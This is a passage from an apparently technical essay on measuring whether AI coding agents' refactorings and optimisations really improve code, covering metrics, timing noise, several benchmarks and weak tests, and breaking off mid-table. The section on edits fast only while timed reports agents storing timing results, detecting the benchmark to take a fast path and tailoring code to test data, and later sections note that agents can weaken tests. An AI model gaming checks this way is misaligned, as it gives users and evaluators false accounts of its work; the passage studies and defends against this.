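Another problem with counting lines and calls is that neither a rise nor a fall is always good. Removing duplicated code lowers the line count, while splitting up a long method usually raises it, and either could be the right edit. Deleting useful comments also lowers the line count if the tool includes comments. The number of calls rises when a developer extracts a method and falls when they inline one.

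Midolo, Tramontana and Di Penta (2026), in *From Human to Machine Refactoring*, cite earlier research in which no readability or complexity metric correlated strongly with how well developers understood the code, or with how well they thought they understood it.

### Code smells and the tools that count them

Smell detectors often rely on fixed limits, such as a maximum method length. If the limit is 100 lines, moving two lines out of a 101-line method removes the smell but hardly changes the code. Another common smell is the magic number, a number that appears in the code without explanation. Defining `FIFTY = 50` at the top of the file and using `FIFTY` instead would pass many detectors without explaining anything. Renaming a local variable usually doesn't change the smell count.

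*RefAgent* (Oueslati, Lamothe and Khomh, 2025) describes a system of four agents that plan, write, compile and test refactorings, working through a Java project one class at a time. With GPT-4o, the system reduced the number of code smells in eight projects by a median of 52.5%, with a median unit test pass rate of 90%.

However, the planning agent received complexity, cohesion and other metrics from DesigniteJava, the same tool the researchers later used to count code smells. They withheld the tool's list of smells from the planner. But smell rules are often limits on metrics like these, so an agent that improves the metrics will tend to reduce the smell count whether or not the code becomes easier to work with.

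In the same study, Oueslati and colleagues also used QMOOD, a set of formulas that turn simple counts into scores for design quality. RefAgent raised the reusability score by about 8% but lowered the understandability score by about 14%. They describe understandability as improved, but only relative to RefGen, an older tool that searches for good sequences of refactorings, which lowered the score by about 20%.

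A drop in the understandability score is weak evidence of harm, because the formula subtracts points for every additional method and class. Extracting a method lowers the score even when it makes the code clearer. Splitting the delivery function, for example, would improve its average complexity but lower its understandability score. Choosing the measure in advance is safer, because an evaluator who chose it after seeing the results could report either an improvement or a decline.

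Smell counts for a single file can also miss damage elsewhere. In *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple*, Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026) examined 1,455 refactorings of Java files by language models and found that 106 (7.3%) appeared to break code elsewhere in the project that called the edited file. Their screening also labelled 93.8% of the refactorings high-risk because they changed interfaces or dependencies, but that label is weak evidence about correctness. Only 65 refactorings had conclusive test results, and 60 of those passed, including 50 labelled high-risk.

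### What agents' refactorings did to real projects

Horikawa and colleagues also used DesigniteJava, on changes that coding agents made to open-source Java projects. They found 51,412 refactorings in 14,998 commits and focused on the 32,611 in commits described as refactoring in their messages. They sorted these into three levels. High-level refactorings change only the signature of a class, method or field (its name, type and other details that the rest of the program relies on). Low-level ones change only the code inside a method, and medium-level ones change both.

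| | High-level | Medium-level | Low-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agents' refactorings | 52.4% | 20.0% | 27.6% |
| Share of people's refactorings | 54.9% | 20.7% | 24.4% |
| Median change in lines per class | +0.10 | −15.25 | – |
| Median change in complexity per class | +0.03 | −2.07 | – |
| Median change in lines per method | +0.11 | −1.79 | −0.42 |
| Median change in complexity per method | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.08 |

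Complexity per class is the sum of the cyclomatic complexities of its methods. The researchers did not measure class-level changes for low-level edits.

Renaming a method or a field counts as high-level, so the level names can mislead. Rename Variable made up 7.6% of the agents' refactorings but 3.3% of people's. With renames of fields (5.3%), parameters (4.9%) and methods (4.3%), the agents' total is 22.1%. The published figures for people imply a total between 10.7% and 15.0% for the same four operations. Renames therefore seem to make up a noticeably larger share of agents' refactorings than of people's, although the two groups' shares for the three levels are similar. The comparison is rough, because the human figures come from a separate study and OpenAI's Codex made 89% of all the agents' commits.

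Most of the structural gains came from medium-level edits such as Extract Method. The median class lost 15 lines and about 2 points of complexity, but complexity per method hardly changed. Horikawa and colleagues warn that some of the complexity may have moved to other classes. Extracting a subclass, for instance, removed a median of 87.5 lines from the original class, and many of those lines must reappear in the new one. The researchers did not add up the changes across whole projects, so it isn't clear how much complexity the agents removed overall.

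The median change per commit was zero for both design smells and implementation smells, but the averages fell by 6.6 and 32.9 respectively, so a small number of commits must have removed many smells. The standardised effect was about −0.03 for both kinds, on a scale from −1 to 1. With thousands of commits, even an effect this small is statistically significant.

Developers may not do much better. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than 10% of human refactorings removed code smells and more than 30% introduced new ones. RefAgent's 52.5% is hard to compare with either result because RefAgent works through a whole project, while a commit usually touches only part of one.

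Renames had almost no effect on any of the structural measures. The researchers point out that this doesn't make renames worthless, because the measures don't account for what names mean.

### Asking a model for readable code

Peitek and colleagues took 230 snippets from a teaching collection of Java algorithms whose contributors follow consistent conventions, so the code arguably needed no work. When first asked to improve readability, GPT-5.1 nevertheless left only 45% of the lines unchanged. By the fifth round, it left 92% unchanged. Over the five rounds, the average snippet grew from 58 lines of code to more than 73, and from 3.1 methods to about 6. Doubling the number of methods would lower the average complexity per method even if every decision point stayed in the code.

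The researchers also made copies of the snippets with meaningless names and comments. In the first round, the model's renames affected 24% of the lines in these copies, compared with 9% in the originals, so it renamed more where the names needed it. Evaluators can use the same method to create tasks in which renaming is clearly an improvement. They can replace a program's good names with meaningless ones, ask the system to make the code readable, and have people compare the new names with the originals.

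When the prompt emphasised naming, renames affected an average of about 20% of the lines in the undamaged snippets per round. They stayed common in the later rounds, when the model was often replacing names it had chosen itself. If it changes a name and later changes it back, at least one of those renames was not an improvement. An evaluator can check for this without human readers by giving the system its own output with the same request and counting the names that return to an earlier form.

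Peitek and colleagues tracked how the code changed but did not test whether people found it easier to read. Midolo and colleagues came a little closer to testing this by using a scoring tool trained on human judgements of readability. They gave GPT-4o-mini 100 Python classes and a list of refactorings to apply where suitable, and repeated the process ten times for each class. On average, 84% of the refactored classes passed all their tests. The refactored code had fewer style warnings and slightly simpler control flow.

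The readability score nevertheless fell from 0.620 to 0.596 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it declined in 70.7% of the classes. The decline is unlikely to be due to chance, because a two-sided test based on the statistic published by Midolo and colleagues gives a p-value of about 0.0001. They describe the difference as not statistically significant, but they tested only for an improvement. The decline is small, with a Cliff's delta of −0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1.

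The study counted 950 uses of Extract Method across all the runs and only five of Rename Variable, so renaming contributed little to the result. These counts seem to come from the model's own lists of its edits, so they may omit some renames. In one example, the model took a class that did arithmetic on complex numbers and replaced the separate calculations with a single helper method, to which each operation passed a small unnamed function. This removed some repetition, but a reader had to trace two pieces of code to understand one addition.

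People might disagree with some of these scores. The tool measures features such as line length, indentation and the wording of names and comments, so a misleading name made of ordinary words could well score as high as an accurate one.

### Measuring the next change

The most direct way to test whether code became easier to maintain is to have someone change it again. Horikawa and colleagues cite a Microsoft study in which refactored parts of Windows 7 had fewer dependencies and fewer defects after release. They call for similar long-term studies of agents' refactorings, including how much effort later changes take. Such studies are slow, and their results are hard to interpret because teams choose which code to refactor. The chosen parts might have improved for other reasons, such as extra attention from experienced developers.

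An evaluator can get an answer sooner by running an experiment. Suppose the shop next asks to raise the threshold for free delivery from 50 to 60. Delivery should then cost 4 for a standard order of 55 and 9 for an express order of 55, and the evaluator can write a fail-to-pass test for each. In the restructured version, the developer has to edit one number. In the original, renamed and split versions, the developer has to edit two, and missing either one will make a test fail. The tests can therefore measure how the refactoring affects the next change, even though they could not measure the refactoring itself.

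A single follow-up request can favour the wrong edit. For this request, the list of fees also needs only one number changed, so it would do as well as the restructured version. The list would probably do worse if the shop asked for a third delivery speed, because the developer would have to rework both the list and the calculation. The evaluator should use several follow-up requests and choose them before seeing any of the edits. Later commits to the same code are a good source of requests, although a developer may have refactored the code to prepare for the next commit, which would make the refactoring look more useful than usual.

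The evaluator then randomly gives each participant either the original or the edited code, without saying which, and records whether the change succeeds and how long it takes. A version with one pointless rename is a useful control, because participants should do no better with it than with the original.

The main obstacle is the number of attempts the experiment needs. If 80% of attempts succeed on the original code and 90% on the edited code, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 200 attempts on each version. Evaluators can run an agent 400 times, but few can recruit that many developers.

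An agent's results show how easy the code is for that agent to change, which may differ from how easy it is for a person. Poor names slowed developers in the C# experiment partly because they spent time returning to the comments, and an agent with the whole file in its context may not be slowed in this way. Names probably matter to agents too, since Peitek and colleagues cite research in which language models did poorly on code with obscured names. Before relying on agents alone, an evaluator could give a few of the follow-up requests to developers and check whether the edited code helps them as well.

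## Measuring whether code became faster

Running time seems a much safer outcome measure than ease of maintenance, because an evaluator can measure it without recruiting developers and renaming a variable almost never makes a program faster. A trivial edit can still appear to make a program faster, because running time varies slightly from run to run. Other programs share the processor, the processor changes its clock speed as it heats up, and data may or may not still be in the cache, the small, fast memory next to the processor.

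### A rename that wins by 7%

Speedup is the old running time divided by the new one. Suppose an evaluator measures 2.00 seconds for a million calls to the delivery function and 1.87 seconds for the version that renames `total` to `amount`. The speedup is 1.07.

To check whether a measured speedup of 1.07 (7%) could be noise, the evaluator repeatedly times the original code against an identical copy. Suppose half of these comparisons show a speedup above 1.00, and 1% show one above 1.07. If the evaluator sets the noise floor at 1.07, an edit that only changes names has a 1% chance of exceeding it when timed once.

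The chance grows quickly if someone tries many edits and keeps the fastest. With *n* attempts it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The middle column below assumes the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 3%, the value implied by this noise floor.

| Renames timed | Average speedup of the fastest | Chance that the fastest exceeds 1.07 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1% |
| 3 | 1.025 | 3% |
| 10 | 1.046 | 10% |
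| 100 | 1.075 | 63% |

A tool that timed a hundred renames and returned the fastest would report an average gain of 7.5% without having improved anything. If the evaluator timed the winning rename again, the average speedup would fall back to 1.00. Raising the threshold would also work. To keep the overall risk at 1% with ten attempts, the evaluator would have to set the threshold at the speedup that only one self-comparison in a thousand exceeds, but estimating that speedup takes thousands of self-comparisons.

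Discarding edits that appear slower than the original has a similar effect. A tool that reverts every such edit would show an average apparent gain of about 1.2% from noise of this size alone.

### Rules, behaviour, then speed

*FrontierRefactor* takes more care over this noise than most benchmarks. Six agent systems attempted each of its 60 tasks three times, making 1,080 runs. Each agent saw the code and a description of the interface it had to preserve, but not the tests or the timed workloads. An edit had to pass three gates in order:

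1. **Rules.** The scorer looks for forbidden libraries, code that inspects the timer, and results saved from one run to the next.
2. **Behaviour.** The edited program must match the original on every check, including its error messages and exit codes. The median task has 57 checks.
3. **Speed.** The scorer runs each workload twice to warm up and five more times for timing, then averages the times after trimming the extremes. The speedup on the worst workload must exceed a threshold.

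The threshold comes from timing the original code against itself. For each task, the researchers made 50 such comparisons in advance and took the 99th percentile as the noise floor. The floors ranged from 1.04 to 1.13, with a median of 1.07. At each evaluation, the scorer makes five more self-comparisons and raises the threshold if the machine is noisier than before. For one sorting task with a floor of 1.08, the threshold rose to 1.26 during one evaluation.

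With only 50 comparisons, the 99th percentile is roughly the largest value observed, and a new self-comparison has about a 1 in 51 chance of exceeding it. The floor alone would therefore let through about 2% of ineffective edits rather than 1%. Requiring the worst workload to exceed the threshold should lower that rate.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the program's behaviour | 306 | 28.3% |
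| Preserved behaviour, slower | 208 | 19.3% |
| Preserved behaviour, within noise | 237 | 21.9% |
| Preserved behaviour, verified as faster | 329 | 30.5% |

Of the 774 runs that preserved behaviour, 445 (57%) showed no verified speedup. Scoring by behaviour alone would have counted all 774 as successes. Some of those edits made the code much slower. A dictionary lookup in TypeScript ran at 0.44 times its old speed, and an image parser in C++ ran at 0.03 times.

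The total of 445 is more reliable than its division into 208 and 237. *FrontierRefactor* labels an edit "slower" if its worst workload has a speedup below 1.00, with no allowance for noise in that direction. The median task has three workloads. If an edit has no effect and each workload is equally likely to measure slightly faster or slightly slower, at least one of the three will fall below 1.00 seven times in eight. Most renames would therefore be labeled "slower", so some of the 208 edits with that label probably had no effect.

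About 370 of the 445 were in-place edits. Agents preserved behaviour in 86.5% of in-place runs but passed all three gates in 17.8%. When they rewrote the code in Rust or Go, they preserved behaviour less often (57.0%) but passed all three gates more often (43.1%), mainly because those languages compile to code that runs faster than Python or JavaScript. A success rate that combines in-place edits and rewrites therefore partly measures the change of language.

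The counts are also safer to use than the average speedups, which range from 1.08 to 1.15 when grouped by agent system but are 1.62 and 2.60 when grouped by type of task. The paper must have calculated the two sets of averages differently.

It also reports that switching off the rules gate would raise Claude Opus 5's success rate from 34% to 68%, because models would use ready-made binaries to do the work. None of the 1,080 runs failed that gate, so the 68% can't come from rescoring them. That figure is better read as a warning about what agents might do if the rules allowed this.

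### A hundredfold gain that shrank to 15%

In one of the runs within noise, GPT-6 Astra was speeding up a Go program that processes YAML, a text format often used for configuration files. In a test the agent built itself, with 10,000 entries in memory, the time fell from 1.54 seconds to between 15 and 20 milliseconds, roughly a hundredfold gain. The edited program passed all 12 behaviour checks, but its speedup on the benchmark's workloads was 1.146, just under the threshold of 1.157.

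Both measurements could be right. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction *p* of the running time becomes *s* times faster, the overall speedup is:

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If code that accounts for 13% of a program's running time becomes a hundred times faster, the whole program becomes 1.15 times faster. *FrontierRefactor* attributes the gap to the agent's test, which used data that fitted in the cache and did not include reading files. Under either explanation, the agent had sped up something that the real workloads spend little time on.

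The edit may still have made the program about 15% faster. Its speedup was above the task's original noise floor of 1.13, and it failed only because the machine was noisier during that evaluation. Longer timing might have shown whether the speedup was real.

Many agents timed their own work, but timing it once was barely associated with success (32.1% against 28.3%, which could be chance). Runs with at least ten rounds of measurement succeeded 42.6% of the time, compared with 21.5% for the rest. Some of that gap reflects differences between systems, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash measured repeatedly in 70.6% of its runs and had the highest success rate.

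In a separate experiment, GPT-6 Astra made three rounds of attempts at 25 tasks. When it received its measured speedup after each round, strict success (passing all three gates) rose from 4 tasks (16%) to 10 (40%). It reached 8 tasks when it retried without feedback, and 7 when the feedback also accounted for noise. Timing feedback may well help, but two more tasks than retrying without feedback is weak evidence. The paper's significance test compares the third round with the first, so it includes the benefit of retrying.

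### Two thirds of the marks for no speedup

Besides strict success, *FrontierRefactor* computes a continuous score with a maximum of 1.5. An edit that passes the behaviour checks and counts as modified gets 0.5 plus half its speedup on the worst workload. Renaming a variable would therefore earn about 1.0, because code that runs at the same speed has a speedup of about 1.

The modification test is meant to stop cosmetic edits from inflating the score, but a rename passes it under the appendix's definition. A program rewritten in another language only has to build and produce a non-empty executable.

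The formula also adds little for real speedups. A 20% speedup scores 1.1, only 0.1 more than a rename. The image parser that ran at 3% of its old speed would score about 0.52, more than the 0.49 for an edit that doubled the speed but failed one of 57 behaviour checks.

As a result, the average score says more about preserving behaviour than about speed:

| System | Preserved behaviour | Average score | Strict success |
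|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 80.0% | 0.86 | 40.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.4% | 0.86 | 30.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.9% | 0.84 | 34.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.0% | 0.80 | 25.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.4% | 0.74 | 26.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 0.71 | 26.1% |

The models rank in the same order by average score as by the share of their edits that preserved behaviour. GPT-6 Astra ties for first place even though DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash verifiably sped up the code nearly a third more often.

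Like strict success, a continuous score could avoid rewarding renames by giving credit only for speedups above the threshold θ. For example, the score could be (r − θ) / (2 − θ), where *r* is the speedup on the worst workload, capped at 2, and negative scores count as zero. This change matters most if developers train a model on the score, which is one of the uses the paper proposes.

### Thresholds in three other benchmarks

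Three older benchmarks take their tasks from optimisations that developers made to open-source projects, and compare the agent's edit with the developer's.

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain et al., 2025) counts an edit as a success if it is correct and reaches at least 95% of the speed of the developer's version. Tasks generally qualify only if the developer's speedup was at least 1.2, so an agent needs a speedup of at least about 1.14. A rename would seldom achieve that on a machine with little timing noise. When two models made eight attempts per task instead of one, the share of tasks solved at least once rose from under 4% to over 12%. Most of that increase is probably real because the targets are so far above the noise, but a user who runs the agent once won't benefit from it.

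In *SWE-Perf*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a statistical test instead of a fixed ratio. They warm up the machine, run each unit test 20 times on each version and discard outliers. A Mann–Whitney test then ranks all the times together and estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference this clear between the two versions. They shorten the original's times by 1%, then 2%, and so on, until the edited version is no longer significantly faster (at *p* < 0.1). The gain is the largest reduction at which the edited version is still significantly faster, and a unit test qualifies if its gain exceeds 5%.

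Agents are scored in the same way. As published, the calculation never returns a negative gain, so noise can raise the average but not lower it. The tested systems scored between 0.41% and 2.26%, compared with 10.85% for the developers. Running the null edit through the same calculation would show how much of a score like 0.41% is noise.

*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) keeps a task if the developer's edit reduced the running time by more than twice the standard deviation of the edited program's running times. An agent's score on a task is its speedup divided by the developer's. Apart from noise, an edit that doesn't change the running time, such as a rename, gets the same score as an empty edit.

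In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked whether these developers' optimisations hold up on other machines. They ran the optimisations three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine and reapplied each benchmark's own rule.

| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Median change in running time | −54.2% | −0.03% | −56.0% |
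| Median standard deviation across the 12 runs, in percentage points | 3.8 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Faster than the original in all 12 runs | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 runs | 39 | 11 | 411 |

Passing all 12 times is a demanding standard, since a task with a 95% chance of passing each time would do so only 54% of the time. Only 39 of GSO's 102 optimisations met it, but 91 were faster every time, so most of the failures were real speedups that sometimes fell below the required ratio.

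SWE-Perf has a more serious problem, because its typical speedup was close to zero, even though its timings varied least of the three. Chen et al. suggest that the benchmark's ordinary unit tests don't put enough load on the optimised code. The way the tasks were found may also have contributed. He et al. first looked for unit tests that ran at least 30% faster, averaged over three runs, and one project had over 220,000 tests per version. With so many tests, a large number will look faster by chance, and the later check at *p* < 0.1 would not remove them all.

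The audit also found that rankings depend on how a benchmark combines its task scores. Eight submissions appear on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards, which order 9 of the 28 pairs differently. GPT-5 is seventh on one and second on the other. SWE-fficiency uses a harmonic mean, which gives very low scores heavy weight. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.225 over 498 tasks, and one task with a score of 0.00134 contributed a third of the sum of reciprocals used to calculate that mean. Without that task, its score would have been about 0.34.

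Chen and colleagues also report that at least one of ten public submissions matched or beat the developer's speed on 384 of 450 tasks. Some of these may be near-ties decided by timing noise. An edit exactly as fast as the developer's would measure as faster in about half of all timings, so at least one of ten such edits almost always would.

### Edits that are fast only while someone is timing them

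Repeating a measurement removes random noise, but the edited code may still be fast only under the test conditions. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), which covers seven agent systems and twelve tasks, warns that large speedups may come from faulty measurement, shortcuts that suit one workload, or overfitting to the visible tests.

Ma and colleagues saw agents store the result of the first timing run and return it in later runs. Other agents wrote code that checked whether the benchmark was calling it and took a faster path only then. Ma and colleagues now run each repetition in a separate process, so stored results don't carry over, and they reject edits that check for the benchmark. Some agents also tailored their edits to the exact size or type of the test data, which Shetty and colleagues saw too. In one GSO task, o4-mini wrote a fast path that worked only for arrays of matching shapes, and tests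 on other inputs revealed this limitation.

### A timing procedure

1. Choose workloads that spend most of their time in the code under edit. *FrontierRefactor* dropped 78 of 184 candidate tasks because the target code took less than half the running time. Show the agent some workloads and keep others hidden for the final measurement.
2. Time the original and the edited program in pairs on the same machine, alternating which goes first, so that a gradual slowdown of the machine affects both equally. Start a fresh process for each run. If the program needs warming up, do it the same way for both versions.
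3. Repeat this for at least ten pairs, calculate the speedup for each pair, and take the median.
4. Put the original and an identical copy through exactly the same steps 100 times. If the edit's result is a median of ten pairs, each self-comparison must be one too. For a workload that takes 2 seconds, this needs a little over an hour.
5. Use the largest of the 100 results as the threshold for "faster" and the smallest as the threshold for "slower". A fresh self-comparison has about a 1% chance of falling outside each one. Report anything in between as no detectable change. Repeat the self-comparisons if the machine or its load changes.
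6. If the agent or the evaluator chose the edit from several candidates by timing them, discard those timings and measure the chosen edit again.
7. Decide in advance how to treat an edit that helps some hidden workloads and slows others. Requiring a gain on all of them is the safest rule against tailored edits, but it also rejects some good ones. Ma and colleagues cite a change to the numerical library NumPy that sped up small arrays at some cost to large ones, and the maintainers accepted it because small arrays were the common bottleneck.
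8. Repeat the measurement on a second type of machine before claiming that the speedup holds in general.

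## Why stricter tests do not remove the problem

A faster program is no use if the edit also made it wrong, so every evaluation needs tests. When weak tests let wrong edits through, the usual remedy is to add more tests. This catches wrong edits but not empty ones, because an empty edit doesn't change what the program does.

### What an added test can fail

The argument has four steps:

1. Refactoring and optimisation must leave behaviour unchanged, so a correct test of that behaviour passes on the original program.
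2. The null edit returns the original program, so it passes that test and every other correct test that anyone adds.
3. Renaming a local variable almost never changes behaviour, so a rename passes nearly all of them too.
4. An added test can therefore lower the pass rate only of edits that change behaviour, and ambitious edits do that most often.

Suppose one tool renames a variable whatever the request, while another restructures the code as asked. Each makes 100 edits, with these invented results:

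| Tool | Pass the old tests | Pass the stricter tests | Correct and as requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renames a variable | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Restructures the code | 80 | 60 | 60 |

The stricter tests expose 20 broken edits, and the restructuring tool's 60% pass rate now accurately measures how often it edits code correctly. But they also widen the gap between it and the higher-scoring renaming tool from 19 points to 39. Anyone choosing by pass rate would choose the wrong tool with either set of tests, and would probably be more confident in the choice after the tests improved.

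Unfair tests widen the gap further. Suppose some tests call a private helper function that a good restructuring removes. If those tests reject six of the 60 good edits, the restructuring tool's score drops to 54%, while the renaming tool's score stays at 99%.

The argument doesn't apply to fail-to-pass tests, which the null edit fails by design. It also holds only if tests give the same result every time. The null edit will sometimes fail a flaky test, which passes or fails at random.

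### Repairs that deleted code

Researchers in automated program repair encountered the problem of weak tests well before language models could edit code. GenProg, an early repair system, searched for changes to C programs that would make every test pass, and its developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined GenProg's 414 published patches. Only 110 produced the right output on the tests, and only five, which fixed two defects between them, were correct.

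The other 304 patches passed because of faults in the scoring scripts. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 test scripts checked that the program exited normally but not that its output was correct. For the language PHP, the scorer used the patched copy of PHP to run the test script, so a patch that crashed PHP could count as a pass.

Of the 110 patches that did pass, 104 were equivalent to deleting a piece of code or making a function return early. Typically, one test exercised a faulty feature and no test required it to work, so removing the feature made the suite pass. One patch removed a faulty check for integer overflow, which reopened a known security hole. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found correct patches for three defects and test-passing patches for 27, compared with two and 18 for GenProg.

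They also repaired the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. That is a satisfactory result in bug repair, because the null edit and a system that can't fix the bugs both score zero. If an evaluator strengthened the tests of a refactoring benchmark in the same way, a tool that returned every file unchanged would rank first.

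An earlier study found that developers could maintain GenProg's patches as accurately as human-written ones, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues point out that this is less surprising given that most of the patches deleted code. Outcome measures such as maintainability can also mislead without a good check on the program's behaviour.

Similar results followed for Java. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) examined 84 test-passing patches for defects in Defects4J, a widely used benchmark, and judged 11 correct and 61 incorrect. In *Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard*, Krafczyk and Schmid (2026) tried deleting one statement at a time from the 655 Defects4J programs whose tests behaved consistently. For 69 of them (10.5%), deleting a single statement made every test pass. The developers' own fix consisted only of deletions in ten of those programs, so the deletions that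 passed in the other 59 are very likely wrong.

This is a useful control edit for repair benchmarks, where the null edit can't reveal much. Using it can also change published results. Krafczyk and Schmid recalculated the score of jGenProg, a Java version of GenProg. jGenProg had fixed 49 of 357 defects (13.7%). Excluding the unreliable defects lowered its score to 12.0%, and excluding those that a wrong deletion could "fix" lowered it to 7.9%.

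### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024. Software engineers helped by screening out tasks with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. The set became the standard measure of coding ability, but it still contained both kinds of test error.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that some wrong patches passed because the scorer skipped test files that the developer's change had not modified. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an average of 7.8% of passing patches that were wrong but passed because of this flaw. For *SWE-ABS* (2026), Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote new tests for all 500 tasks. These tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that had previously passed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. Yu and colleagues read 100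 of the rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes.

In one Django task, the new code had to give a database password to another program as text. The original test used only a text password, so twenty-five patches passed without converting the password to text. They would have failed on a numeric password.

The null score, which is the score for making no edit, is zero here, so the lower figures are closer to the truth. However, the new tests also needed correcting. On inspection, 53 of the 500 new suites contained tests tied to details of the developer's own fix. Without that inspection, more than a tenth of the tasks would have been unfair.

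OpenAI found that many of the original tests were unfair. In February 2026, it announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its engineers had audited the 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One task asked for better handling of Python type hints, but its tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the description did not mention.

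The 59.4% is a share of those hard tasks only, and comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be passed fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

The second reason was contamination. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. This makes unfair tests worse, because a model that remembers the developer's solution can satisfy a requirement missing from the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned an unstated parameter that it associated with a later version of Django.

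OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because they check too little. A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues' method lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 points on a sample of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

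### Coverage and mutation score

Before adding tests, an evaluator needs to know what the existing ones miss. A test cannot find a fault in a line it never runs, so the simplest guide is coverage, the share of lines that run during testing. Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, cite earlier research in which many developers' tests did not adequately exercise the refactored methods and fields.

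In the delivery example, the two tests run six of the eight statements in the body of the original function, missing `return 5` and `return 4`. The restructured version has four statements, and the same tests run all of them. Coverage rises from 75% to 100% without any change to the tests.

Even tests with full coverage can miss errors. If the restructured version had `>= 40` in place of `>= 50`, both tests would still run every line and pass, but orders between 40 and 49 would wrongly get free delivery.

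The mutation score, the share of deliberately planted faults that the tests detect, reveals gaps like this. Here are seven such faults for the restructured function:

| Planted fault | Do the two tests detect it? |
|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `>` | Yes |
| 50 becomes 60 | Yes |
| 50 becomes 40 | No |
| Free delivery costs 1 | Yes |
| Standard delivery costs 3 | Yes |
| Express adds 6 | Yes |
| Express subtracts 5 | Yes |

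The mutation score is 6 out of 7, or 86%. A test checking that a standard order of 49 costs 4 would catch the surviving fault.

Yu and colleagues used both methods and reported their effects separately. Their first set of model-written tests rejected at least one passing patch on 190 tasks. Adding tests for uncovered lines raised the count to 198. They then had a model write plausible but wrong fixes and add a test for each one that passed the existing tests, which raised the count to 251. The process cost $4.98 for each task on which it exposed a bad patch, or about $1,250 in all, not counting the time people spent inspecting the tests. Mutation testing also requires a test run for each planted fault.

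Models can write the extra tests, but they often get the expected results wrong. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) had eight models write tests for small programs and kept only the programs on which every test passed. They then changed each program and asked for new tests. After a change in behaviour, 66% of the new tests passed. Over 99% of the failing tests would have passed on the original program, so the models had apparently tested for the original behaviour. After harmless changes, such as a misleading variable name, 79% passed. Some of that drop from 100% may come from selection, since a second set of tests for the unchanged programs might also have included failures.

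A simple safeguard for a behaviour-preserving task is for the evaluator to write the tests before seeing any edit, run them on the original program, and discard or correct any that fail.

### Generated inputs and proofs

Another way to test an edit is to run the old and new programs on generated inputs and compare their outputs, so that the old program supplies the expected results. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) used this method on six models, most of them now old. The models had to simplify or speed up short Python programs, and the study tested each edit on 1,000 or 2,000 inputs.

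Of 3,538 edits that ran, 933 (26%) gave a different result on at least one input. The programs' existing tests missed 202 of those. Having more tests made little difference. The tests missed 22% of the changed programs both in the dataset with about 21 tests per program and in the one with three.

Switching from tests to generated inputs lowers the models' combined pass rate from about 79% to 74%. A null edit, which returns the program unchanged, would score 100% on either. The prompt told the models to do this if they could not edit the program safely, but Dristi and Dwyer don't report how often the models did so. GPT-4o had the lowest rate of changed behaviour, at 19%, and Codestral had the highest, at 35%. GPT-4o may have edited more carefully, or it may have returned the program unchanged more often.

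The largest task in this method is describing which inputs are valid. Dristi and Dwyer could reuse descriptions that GPT-4 had written and people had checked. A program that reads files, uses a network or depends on the current time needs much more preparation.

A formal proof of equivalence covers every input. A tool translates both programs into logic and searches for an input on which they differ; if it can show that none exists, the programs are equivalent. For the delivery function, four cases are enough:

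| | Original, bug fixed | Restructured |
|---|---|---|
| Express, total at least 50 | 5 | 0 + 5 |
| Express, total under 50 | 9 | 4 + 5 |
| Standard, total at least 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard, total under 50 | 4 | 4 |

Loops, outside libraries and stored data make it much harder to prove that an edited program is equivalent to the original, so such proofs are mostly practical for short, self-contained functions. No test of behaviour can be stricter than a proof of equivalence, but an edit that changes nothing still passes, because every program is equivalent to itself.

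### Guarding the tests

An agent that can edit a whole project can also weaken its tests. *FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark designed with this in mind, contains 228 Java projects that build on Java 8 but not on Java 17, so leaving them unchanged scores zero. The migrated project must compile, pass all the original tests, and keep its line coverage within five percentage points of the original.

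| System | Compiled | Also passed tests | Also kept coverage | Test-passing runs lost at the last step |
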